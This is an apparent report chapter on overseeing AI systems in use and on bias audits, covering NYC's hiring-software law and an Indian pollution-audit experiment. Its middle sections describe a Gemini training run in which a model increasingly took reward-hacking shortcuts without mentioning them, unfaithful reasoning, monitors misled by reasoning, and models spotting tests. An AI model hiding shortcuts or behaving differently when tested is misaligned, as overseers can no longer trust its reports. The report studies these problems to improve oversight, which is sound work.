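| Downloaded open models | A gang runs its own copy of a model to forge payslips | Checking payslips against tax records | Which model the gang used, and for what else |
| Downstream products | A charity's advice app, built on the provider's model, wrongly tells people they don't qualify | Contracts that require the app's maker to report faults | People who believed the app and never applied |
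| Harm off the platform | A chatbot helps a user track down a former partner, and the stalking happens in the street | Reports from police, courts and victims' groups | Cases in which nobody connects the crime with the chatbot |

Downloaded models are the hardest case, because anyone can run one without sending data to its developer. A participant in the NIST workshops described such models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". If the developer discovers a fault, it can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it. Watermarks, hidden patterns that identify text as AI-generated, might help investigators trace some of the output, but Rao and colleagues cite research finding that hostile users can easily remove them.

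Providers of paid services know more about how their systems are used, but often not enough. Their customers may build products for other people, and privacy law or a contract may prevent those customers from sharing logs with the provider. The provider then sees a request for legal advice without knowing whether a lawyer or a frightened claimant will read the answer.

### Harm that no single file shows

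Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 3% of applicants from one ethnic minority and 2% of all others. If 20,000 members of the minority apply each year, 600 are wrongly refused, 200 more than at the 2% rate. Nobody can tell which 200 of those refusals are the extra ones. A reviewer who opens any of the 600 files finds an ordinary mistake, corrects it and closes the case.

Reviewers would have to read about 3,800 random decisions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Even if the monthly sample of 400 decisions contained only these files, it would take more than 19 months to supply them. Having a model screen the files first would reduce the reviewers' work, if the model is equally accurate for both groups. The office must also know who belongs to the minority, which it may not record.

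A group can fare worse even when every decision about its members is right. The assistant might ask applicants with foreign diplomas for one more document, and each request would be defensible. If this delays payment by three days for 20,000 people, they wait 60,000 extra days in total, but an audit that looks only for wrong decisions finds nothing. The log already records waiting times, so the office can compare them for everyone. A difference doesn't prove unfairness, since the groups may have different jobs and documents, but auditors can use it to decide where to look.

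Incident reports are badly suited to harm that is spread across thousands of people and perhaps unobservable in any one of them. For example, a woman who waited three days longer than her neighbour has no incident to report. Rao and colleagues quote researchers who ask how a reporting scheme could capture such harm.

The harm can also come from how the parts interact, even when each works correctly. Suppose the scanner drops accents, so that "Núñez" becomes "Nunez". The scanning firm's tests show that it reads 99.5% of characters correctly. The earnings database returns a record only when the names match exactly, as its specification requires. The assistant, following the rules, recommends refusal when an applicant has no earnings record. Each supplier can truthfully report that its product passed, while the office refuses people with accents in their names.

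*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes the same problem in hiring. Software that extracts facts from CVs may be unbiased on its own but contribute to discrimination once an employer connects it to another firm's ranking software and sets a cut-off score. The employer can't inspect either product, and the suppliers can't see how the employer uses them. Sharma and Molamohammadi conclude that no party can see enough to audit the combined system, even if all of them cooperate.

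Sharma and Molamohammadi base their case on a review of the literature and three laws, with no measurements of their own, and their conclusion seems a little too strong. An employer can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the name and compare the results at the end of the chain. That would show whether the combined system treats the names differently, but not which part is responsible. Finding that part requires the suppliers' help, and each may prefer to blame the others. Sharma and Molamohammadi also recommend auditing the integrated system and passing documentation from one firm to the next.

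### Signals that improve while behaviour does not

Many companies monitor AI models by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This can reveal a problem that the final answer hides, as long as the written reasoning still reflects what the model does. An accident at Google showed how training can weaken that connection.

A model in training sometimes earns a good grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding model might write a program that only returns the answers the tests expect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the detailed figures in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*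 (Cheng, 2026).

During training, wording associated with shortcuts fell by 61% in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the wording would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

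If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, there were 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start. The number taken silently would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459. The number the model mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801, a much smaller drop than the 61% fall in wording.

The result comes from one small training run that was not part of any production model, so it doesn't show that Google's released models hide shortcuts this way. It also doesn't show that the model set out to deceive anyone, since the penalty only discouraged certain words. Reading the reasoning can still be useful, because the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end.

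The practical danger for systems in use is retraining them on whatever their monitors flag. Suppose handlers complain that the assistant's explanations too often include "earnings could not be verified", and the provider trains the assistant until the phrase disappears. The explanations will look better, but the assistant may still fail to verify earnings, and handlers will no longer be warned. Google could detect the divergence because it examined the solutions as well as the words. A provider can do the same by keeping at least one measure of behaviour out of training.

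According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training its models directly against its monitors and encourages other companies to preserve readable reasoning too. The blogger thinks this kind of restraint has prevented serious damage so far, but that monitoring is getting harder for other reasons, possibly including indirect pressure from training.

Written reasoning was an incomplete record even before anyone put pressure on it. In a 2025 Anthropic test described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Other researchers have since argued that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations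 that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

Showing a monitor the reasoning behind a model's actions can make it miss more violations. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, one OpenAI model checked records in which another had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. According to Exame, OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or a reason for the difference. A plausible explanation for an action may have led the monitor to accept it, as it might lead a human reviewer to. Other researchers found situations in which the reasoning helped, so a service should measure the effect on its own monitor and have some reviewers judge the actions before they read the explanation.

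### When a model recognises the test

Planted cases are one of the few ways to measure what a monitor misses, and invented applications let outsiders test the assistant. Both methods depend on the system treating a test like real work, but OpenAI has found that each new generation of its models is better at telling the two apart, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Newer models notice inconsistent answers from tools, artificial data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response.

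*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings with how they behaved at comparable moments in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, whereas the usual worry is that a model behaves well in the test and badly afterwards.

The models often wrote that they were being tested, and did so far more in the test than in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Models that correctly identified the aim succeeded 61% of the time. Those that thought the test measured resistance to malicious instructions succeeded only 23% of the time, perhaps because they treated a genuine warning as a trick. The researchers could match test cases with real ones only approximately,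 and they tested only six models.

A test score can therefore be too high or too low, and the error may grow with the next model. If the benefits office tested its assistant with three same-day applications that differed only in earnings (€490, €560 and €610), they would look odd to a careful clerk and might look odd to the assistant. Copying closed files and changing one detail in each would be more realistic, but OpenAI warns that a model can recognise even a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent results. Hsu and Arnesen have begun tracking the gap between tests and real use directly. Any service can do this by reviewing a random sample of real cases by the same standard as its tests.

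### Counting what two channels both miss

An office can estimate how many violations nobody has found if it has two separate ways of finding them. Biologists use this method to estimate fish populations. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check how many of the fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose that in one month a chatbot service's monitor finds 60 violations and users report 20, all of which reviewers confirm. Twelve cases are on both lists. The monitor therefore found 12 of the 20 that users reported, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all violations, the 60 it found imply a total of about 100:

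estimated total = (found by monitor × reported by users) / found by both = (60 × 20) / 12 = 100

| | Users reported | Users did not report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitor found** | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| **Monitor missed** | 8 | 32 (estimated) | 40 (estimated) |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 (estimated) | 100 (estimated) |

The service knows of 68 violations and can infer about 32 more, for a total of about 100. This estimate is rough because only 12 cases appear in both the flags and the complaints, and the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 70 to 125. Staff also have to recognise when a flag and a complaint concern the same case, since every match they overlook raises the estimate.

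The method assumes that a case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Suppose staff run a more sensitive version of the monitor on every conversation that a user reports, and it finds four more of the reported violations. The monitor's total rises to 64 and the overlap to 16, so the estimate falls to 80, although the true number of violations hasn't changed. The overlap grew because staff used the reports to decide where to run the more sensitive monitor, but the formula assumes that the monitor finds unreported violations at the same higher rate.

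Channels can be linked unintentionally. Blatant threats are easy for both the monitor and users to spot, so both lists fill up with blatant cases. Suppose the service has 100 such violations and another 100 so subtle that neither the monitor nor any user notices them. The counts would still be 60, 20 and 12, and the estimate would still be 100 instead of 200, because the method can count only violations that either channel had some chance of finding.

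The estimate is too high when users are less likely to report cases that the monitor has flagged. For example, if the service cuts off a conversation as soon as the monitor flags it, users have less opportunity to report it. With 14 user reports, 6 of them on cases the monitor also flagged, the formula gives 140.

A third channel, such as complaints that reach the police, would let the service check whether any two of its lists overlap more than they would by chance. It wouldn't help with the 100 subtle cases if the police never hear of them. To find those, reviewers have to read conversations that nobody flagged. If the 100 are scattered among a million conversations, reviewers would need to read about 30,000 at random, by the rule of three, for a 95% chance of coming across even one, and they would still have to recognise it.

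## What happened when New York City required audits of hiring software?

Suppose a department store in Queens uses software to choose which job applicants to interview. Since July 2023, it may do this only if an independent auditor has tested the software for bias within the past year. New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial software, as Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) note in *Null Compliance*, so its hiring law provides an unusually long record of the results of compulsory audits.

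### What the law demands

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) passed the City Council in November 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules, postponed the start twice, and began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. The law and rules require an employer that screens people with an "automated employment decision tool" to have an independent auditor test the tool every year and to publish a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and a notice on its careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

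Auditors do not count as independent if they helped build, sell or use the tool, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor still picks the auditor.

The law covers employers and employment agencies, for both hiring and promotion, but not the vendors that sell the software. It applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DCWP's rules define that phrase narrowly, to mean that the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A store that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and a manager's rating 60% needs no audit, but a store that uses the same software with the weights reversed does. Applicants can't see the weights at either store.

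The rules also leave much of the audit unspecified. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the auditor has to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

A first violation costs up to $500, and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

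### How the impact ratio works

Suppose half of the store's 400 applicants are women, and the software picks 60 of the 200 men and 45 of the 200 women. The selection rates are 30% and 22.5%. The auditor divides each group's rate by that of the most selected group:

impact ratio = 22.5% / 30% = 0.75

Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This rule of thumb doesn't define illegal discrimination, but lawyers and employers pay close attention to it. Local Law 144 doesn't mention the rule or set a pass mark of its own. The store therefore complies if it publishes its 0.75, but it would break the law if it withheld its ratio, even if that ratio were a perfect 1.00.

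The ratio is also imprecise. With 200 applicants in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the store's 0.75 runs from about 0.54 to 1.05, so the software might treat women much worse than men or slightly better. The rules require the ratio but not a confidence interval.

Auditors must repeat the calculation for each racial or ethnic group and each combination of sex and race. In the city's worked example, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, a group of 12 people. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool.

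For software that scores candidates instead of selecting them, the rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, object that employers set their own cut-offs. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the published ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.33.

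### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (5%) had posted an audit.

That figure doesn't measure how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have concluded that its tool doesn't "substantially assist" anyone, might not know about the law, or might be hiding an audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether the missing document is a violation. Based on their data, the violation rate could be anywhere from zero, if only the 14 employers used covered tools, to 95%, if all 267 did.

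The researchers wrote to the employers to check. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, two supplied audits that the search had missed, and one said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may differ for warehouses or restaurants.

The reports that employers published looked favourable, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers with worse results withheld them, but they cannot prove it. Auditors in a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that threshold and that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report that showed low ratios for two groups.

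An employer's lawyer might well recommend hiding a ratio of 0.75. If the employer publishes it, any rejected applicant who is thinking of suing can see it, and so can the federal agency that enforces discrimination law. The fine for hiding it could be large, but the employer pays only if somebody notices. If the chance of being caught in a given year is 1%, even the maximum fine of $547,500 has an expected cost of about $5,500.

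### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against biased hiring tools, but the team published its data and code.

In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This figure isn't directly comparable with Wright and colleagues' 9 in 386, which counts ratios rather than audits. An audit can contain two dozen or more ratios, so their nine low ones could be spread across as many as nine of their 13 distinct reports. A single low ratio also doesn't prove bias, because the more small groups an auditor compares, the more likely it is that at least one ratio falls below 0.8 by chance.

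Missing data were a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and a few reports had more unknown applicants than known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the unknown applicants could change each ratio. Suppose the store's software also screened 50 people who did not state their sex, and all of them were women. If the software rejected all 50, it picked 45 of 250 women, or 18%, and the ratio is 0.60. If it picked all 50, it picked 38% of the women, a higher rate than for men.

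Under such extreme assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones in sex and race, that share fell to 28%. These figures show that a tool with a published ratio of 0.9 could still have a true ratio below 0.8, but they don't estimate how many tools are biased.

The rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. For the store, that means a group of fewer than eight people, whose ratio would be nearly meaningless. But vendors may pool applicants from many employers, and in a pool of 100,000 people the rule can exclude a group of 1,900, which is plenty for a reliable ratio. A minimum number of people would have been a better test than a percentage. In Wright's reports, auditors left out 20% of the ratios under this rule, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

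Pooling employers' data also makes it hard to learn about any one employer. An employer may rely on an audit that uses other companies' data if it contributes its own or has never used the tool. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on.

Auditors may use test data when there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In some cases, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such scores are the same on average for men and women, regardless of how the software scores real applicants.

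Some reports also broke clear rules. The law requires audits to state when the employer began using the tool, but 86% did not. In 54%, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. The law also requires a new audit every year while the tool is in use, but only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a successor in 2024. This figure is also ambiguous because of null compliance, since the other employers may have stopped using their tools.

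### What the auditors experienced

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. Most liked the law's purpose but thought it worked poorly.

The auditors' main practical difficulty was getting data. The law applies to the employer, but the vendor usually holds the records and has no duty to hand them over. Some auditors ran into non-disclosure agreements, and one had to be "kind of aggressive" to get what the audit needed. Some clients had no records of race or gender, and at least one wrongly believed that this made bias impossible. Another, with no gender data, assumed that half its applicants were women because half the country is. Some auditors guessed race or sex from people's names, which the city prohibits.

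The rules left so much room in choosing data that, one auditor said, someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor also said that comparing every group with the one that did best, instead of with a group chosen beforehand, undermines the statistics.

Interviewees disagreed about what an auditor was. Some sold advice to the companies they audited, which US law restricts for auditors of listed companies' accounts. Others refused the title because they thought an auditor should not give any advice. In a few early audits, the employer used another of its own departments as the auditor, on the theory that this was independent enough.

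Some clients did change as a result. One auditor said the work gave staff who had never discussed their hiring software a shared document to discuss, and other auditors used the law to sell broader advice on managing AI. The study covers only people willing to talk, and some of its researchers had taken part in the public debate on the city's rules. It also shares two researchers with *Null Compliance*, so the two studies are not fully independent.

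### Complaints that never arrived

In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement over the two years to June 2025. The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt give a fuller summary in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers, and Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which carries out audits under the law. Both businesses gain if employers expect tougher enforcement, but their accounts of the main findings agree.

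DCWP relied mainly on complaints. To test how these were handled, the comptroller's staff called 311, the city's general helpline, posing as people with complaints about hiring software. DLA Piper reports that 75% of these calls never reached DCWP. Operators sent many callers to other agencies, and told one to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

Even a working helpline helps only applicants who know that software screened them. If an employer breaks the law by not posting a notice, applicants have no reason to suspect the screening. Suppose one affected applicant in a hundred finds out, one in ten of those calls 311, and one call in four gets through. DCWP then receives one complaint for every 4,000 affected applicants. Timko and Schmidt report that complaints were extremely rare and that DCWP had not looked into why.

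The department reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative. It chose them from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell researchers and the ACLU, so it examined only employers that had already made some effort to comply. The department found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way employers had posted the results. Nobody has fully investigated these potential violations, but if all 17 are real, the department's review caught about 6% of them.

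The comptroller's auditors blamed the poor result on DCWP's methods. DCWP had a formal workbook for such reviews but did not use it, and it did not consult the city's technology office, though it could have. Its few enforcement actions lacked detail, and it had not checked whether the employers fixed the faults.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The shortage of staff may have been real, but the lack of evidence means little. A department that waits for complaints, loses most of the test calls and reviews only employers with published audits would see no such evidence even if non-compliance were widespread.

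DCWP accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, staff training, technical help with reviews, and monitoring of the yearly audit requirement. It declined to research why there were so few complaints, to set up ways of finding violators without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations, though it might look at some. Presumably one of these three is the recommendation it partly accepted.

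### Which faults were in the law?

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint. The comptroller concluded that the law allowed proactive enforcement, which DCWP rarely used. The comptroller's reading seems better, because the law's enforcement section doesn't require a complaint before DCWP can act. The department's commissioner can also issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). DCWP could have drawn 300 employers at random and asked each what software it used and how it weighed the results. If all 300 had complied, DCWP could have used the rule of three to estimate that less than about 1% of employers were breaking the law.

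The remaining faults belong to different bodies, which matters for anyone copying the law.

| Fault | Who could correct it | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| An employer may keep using a tool whatever its ratio | City Council | Set a minimum, or require an explanation and a repair |
| Vendors need not give auditors data | City Council, if its powers reach vendors elsewhere | Make access a condition of selling to city employers |
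| Employers decide whether their tool is covered | DCWP, whose rules define "substantially assist" | Cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants |
| Ratios at the median say little about real cut-offs | DCWP, through its rules | Require the ratio at the cut-off the employer uses |
| Audits are scattered and employers overwrite old ones | City Council or DCWP | Keep a public register |
| Complaints go astray and reviews miss violations | DCWP, with no change to any rule | Look for violators directly, and use the workbook |

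Even with perfect enforcement, the first five faults would have remained. Every employer with a covered tool would have published its ratios on time, but an employer with a ratio of 0.33 could have kept using the tool without being fined under this law. Other laws against discrimination would still apply, but somebody would have to bring a case.

A minimum ratio would also create problems. An employer could choose the cut-off or the data that brought the result just above 0.8, and a fair tool could fail because one group was small. Wright and colleagues accept that any minimum would be somewhat arbitrary but still prefer having one. Requiring an investigation when a tool's ratio is below 0.8, rather than banning the tool, would limit the harm from false alarms.

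The law's supporters expected that publishing audits would lead applicants to avoid biased employers and employers to switch to fairer tools. There is little evidence for this, since trained students clicked through an average of 19 pages in unsuccessful searches for an audit. Even an applicant who found one would not know whether managers were any fairer than the software, because no law requires employers to publish the same ratios for their managers' decisions.

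But New York never seriously enforced its law, so its experience is good evidence against relying on complaints for enforcement and weaker evidence about compulsory audits in general.

### A more aggressive department

New York's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has since given DCWP more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. By April 2026, the law firm Gibson Dunn was telling companies to reassess their compliance (*New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership*, 2026). In November, WilmerHale reported that the department had a new research and analytics division and listed algorithmic decision-making among its priorities. It advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Most of the department's other priorities concern consumers, such as hidden fees and subscriptions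 that are hard to cancel.

In the autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing the city's existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The Council has also ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, under the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026).

A bigger staff could conduct better reviews, but it would still see few cases if it waited for complaints. The department's refusal to search for violators dates from before Levine took over, and he could reverse it without a new law from the Council.

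## How can an outsider tell real oversight from compliance theatre?

An employer in New York can pay for a bias audit, publish an impact ratio of 0.33, keep using the software and still comply with the hiring law. This is close to compliance theatre, which is oversight that meets formal requirements but could not detect or correct a real fault. An outsider usually sees only the final report, which can look much the same whether the audit was thorough or empty, so it helps to know how empty audits come about.

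### Why empty oversight arises

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that organisations adopt departments, policies and procedures partly to gain legitimacy and avoid accusations of negligence, because laws, professions and public opinion treat some of these structures as signs of a well-run organisation. Most theorists at the time assumed that organisations set them up to coordinate their work. A safety department can serve these other purposes even if it makes nobody safer.

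Official rules often fit daily work badly. Enforcing them strictly would make the mismatch public, and abandoning them would lose the organisation its good reputation. Meyer and Rowan argue that the stable solution is "decoupling", in which the rules stay on paper and staff work as they think best. Managers then have a reason to avoid close inspection. Figures on results tend to disappear. Hospitals, for example, count the patients they treat but try to ignore cure rates. Accrediting agencies and government bodies go along with this because accepting a credential is easier than inspecting the work.

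The benefits office could decouple its human review in the same way without anyone lying. Its rules would require handlers to check every recommendation, but the handlers would accept most of them within 40 seconds, and no manager would read the log that records this.

Meyer and Rowan propose their account of decoupling without measuring it, and their examples are mostly schools, hospitals and government agencies. But they expect decoupling mainly where outsiders find the results hard to judge, as with much AI oversight. A claimant can't tell whether the office's error rate is 2% or 4%, and hardly anyone outside an AI company can tell how well it controls its strongest models.

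In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) argues that political demands for accountability have created expectations that audits can't easily meet. An auditor who can't judge the work itself can still check internal controls, for example by confirming that a policy exists and that somebody signed the form. Organisations then arrange their work to be easy to audit, which can make the work worse.

Distrust can also move from the company to its auditor. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) uses Power's phrase "regress of mistrust" for this. If nobody can see how auditors reach their conclusions, somebody has to audit the auditors, and then somebody has to audit those second auditors. New York has a partial version of this chain, in which a city department reviews the audits done by employers' auditors and the state comptroller audits the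 department.

*Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) examines how American companies responded to the Civil Rights Act. Virtually all of them now have antidiscrimination policies, yet women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior jobs, and tend to earn less. Edelman argues that the law was broad and ambiguous, so managers largely decided what it meant in practice. Courts then came to accept the policies as evidence of compliance without examining closely whether they worked.

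The law professor Kimberly Krawiec lists three factors that Edelman blames for this kind of symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and intermediaries who interpret the law for companies. New York's hiring law has all three to some degree. Employers decide whether their software "substantially assists" a decision, the ratio the law requires can differ greatly from the ratio at the employer's actual cut-off, and some auditors also sell advice.

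Courts may soon have to judge AI audits. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory. Caputo argues that because judges can't redo an agency's science, they have long checked instead that it kept a record and gave reasons. Under such procedures, changing one number in the US air-quality standard for fine particles took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. Caputo proposes that courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy.

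Letting agencies use audits as evidence in court could reward good audits, and one evaluation of a system could serve for many decisions. But if judges accept AI audits as readily as they accepted antidiscrimination policies, empty audits will become more useful to agencies because they will also offer protection in court.

Writers on AI have a harsher term, "audit-washing", modelled on greenwashing. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu used it in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) for weak audits that give false assurance and let a company claim credit for work it hasn't done. The term suggests that the company does this knowingly. Under Meyer and Rowan's theory, compliance theatre can arise without that intent, so an outsider who looks only for dishonest people will miss much of it.

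### What routine paperwork is good for

Meyer and Rowan also see value in ceremony. People who publicly commit to a procedure often feel bound to make things work behind the scenes, and the two sociologists call the resulting good faith "in no way fraudulent". They suggest that it may make organisations more effective in the long run. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of Edelman's book, leaves the question of when symbolic structures might be effective to future research.

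Routine records can become useful long after they are made. Anthropic could find its model's false murder tip 72 days late because a transcript existed. In New York, one auditor reported that the required audit had given staff their first shared document about their hiring software.

An outsider should ask for records that could later be used as evidence against the office, such as a log entry that reads "accepted after 40 seconds". A signed statement that "human oversight is in place" is much less useful because it records nothing that anyone could check.

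### Seven tests

An outsider can put these questions to any arrangement for checking a system in use.

| Test | What would count as passing |
|---|---|
| Could the audit have come out badly? | The auditor set the standard, the sample and the pass mark in advance, and a system well over the limit would probably have failed |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | Somebody other than the audited organisation chooses; the fee covers the work and doesn't depend on the result |
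| Did the auditor see raw records? | The auditor drew cases from the complete log and could trace each published figure back to them |
| Do reviewers catch planted faults? | Reviewers who don't know which cases are planted catch a share promised in advance, including new kinds of fault |
| Does a second auditor reach the same result? | Somebody independent redoes a random part of the audit, and the auditors publish the differences |
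| Do findings lead to repairs? | Each finding has a person responsible, a deadline and a later check that the fault has gone |
| Can anyone stop the system? | A named person has the authority, has used or practised it, and can show how long it took |

### Could the audit have come out badly?

An outsider can often tell real oversight from compliance theatre by the sample size in the report. Suppose the benefits office promises that at most 2% of its decisions are wrong, and the true rate is 4%. An auditor who reads 50 random decisions, and fails the office if more than one is wrong, will pass it about 40% of the time. If the auditor reads 400 and allows eight errors, the chance of a pass falls to about 2%. If the office passed, either audit would lead to a report that an independent auditor had found it within its limit.

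Lam and colleagues want auditors to judge systems against published criteria that each system either clearly meets or clearly fails. Without a clear standard for passing, no system can fail an audit. The criteria would also make auditors' work comparable. The researchers belong to BABL AI, a firm that has carried out audits under New York's law, so they would benefit if such audits became standard.

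Most algorithm audits reportedly never become public, often because of the client's confidentiality agreement. A reader who sees only published reports may therefore see only the good results. An auditor's full record is more informative. Suppose 5% of an auditor's clients have a serious fault, and the audits catch half of those faults. The chance of 200 clean reports in a row is about 0.6% (0.975²⁰⁰). An auditor with such a record probably either has unusually good clients or rarely catches their faults.

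### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay the auditor comes from factories in India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm. The firm's staff visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the state regulator.

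The system had many safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and fresh certification every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

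In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new rules for two years. The other plants continued to hire their own auditors.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat check but not the dates. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

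To measure how honest the old system was, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants that had hired their own auditors, without warning those auditors. The auditors reported 93% of readings for dust in chimney gas as within the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it.

| | Plant hires the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Extra readings, of all pollutants, that audits wrongly showed as within the limit | 29 in 100 | 5 in 100 |
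| Dust readings that auditors put just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that the colleges put in the same range | 19% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though some suspicious clustering below the limit remained. Better auditors do not explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants they were assigned.

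About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network that several of the economists belong to, gives this as a 28% fall. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The result also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

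The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. These plants faced the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or ordered a power cut in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit. Accurate reports changed plants' behaviour where the regulator was prepared to act on them.

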